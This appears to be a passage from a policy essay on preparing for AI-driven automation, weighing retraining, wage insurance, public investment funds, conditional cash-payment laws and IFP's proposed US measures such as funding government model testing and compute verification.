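Retraining helps if there is better-paid work to move into. Even now, its results are mixed. Randomised trials have found large and lasting gains from programmes that screen applicants and train them for specific jobs with local employers. But a trial of the main US federal programme found that giving people access to training money did not raise their earnings within 30 months. A course that costs $20,000 and raises pay by $8,000 a year takes two and a half years to pay for itself, so the new job has to last at least that long.

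Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. A US programme for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $25 an hour to $20 would receive another $2.50 an hour. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. The programme probably paid for itself, because it increased tax revenue and reduced spending on unemployment benefits.

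Insurance works when only a few people claim at once. If 2% of workers each receive $10,000 a year, the other 98% pay about $204 each. If half of all workers claim, each of the others pays $10,000. Under full automation nearly everyone would have a claim, and a retrained worker would compete with the same machines in the new job. Insurance and retraining therefore suit a slow or partial transition, in which people can move to work that machines can't do. They might also help in the first years of a fast one, but income from capital would soon have to replace them.

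### What would be worth doing at either speed?

IFP recommends 23 measures for the United States, which it chose partly because they would be cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own research. One would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a budget of at least $84 million a year, so that officials can test models themselves. This is tiny compared with what companies spend on AI. Others would protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. Better defences against hackers and disease outbreaks would be valuable whatever happens with AI.

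Work on verification should start early, because an agreement with China would need it and the work can't be done quickly in a crisis. IFP proposes building a data centre that outsiders can fully inspect. The AI Futures Project would require companies to practise verification by using 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research. If AI progress were slow, the research would still be useful and the government could drop the requirement.

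Some items on IFP's list are safer under one forecast than the other. Tighter chip export controls might preserve the time that a slowdown needs, but they could also convince China that the United States is trying to win rather than cooperate. More power stations for data centres would help the economy in a slow transition but speed up AI in a fast one.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend improving consumption taxes and creating public investment funds before revenue from labour taxes falls. A fund that holds AI shares pays little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if AI takes over most work, so the government doesn't have to predict which will happen. The fund could still lose money, which is a reason to hold a broad mix of companies rather than only today's AI leaders.

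Governments could also pass laws now that take effect only under stated conditions. For example, a cash payment could begin automatically if average wages fell by 10% within a year. Legislators would have time to debate the terms, and people would get help without waiting for a new law. Payroll records would make a better trigger than national accounts, which statisticians often revise months later.
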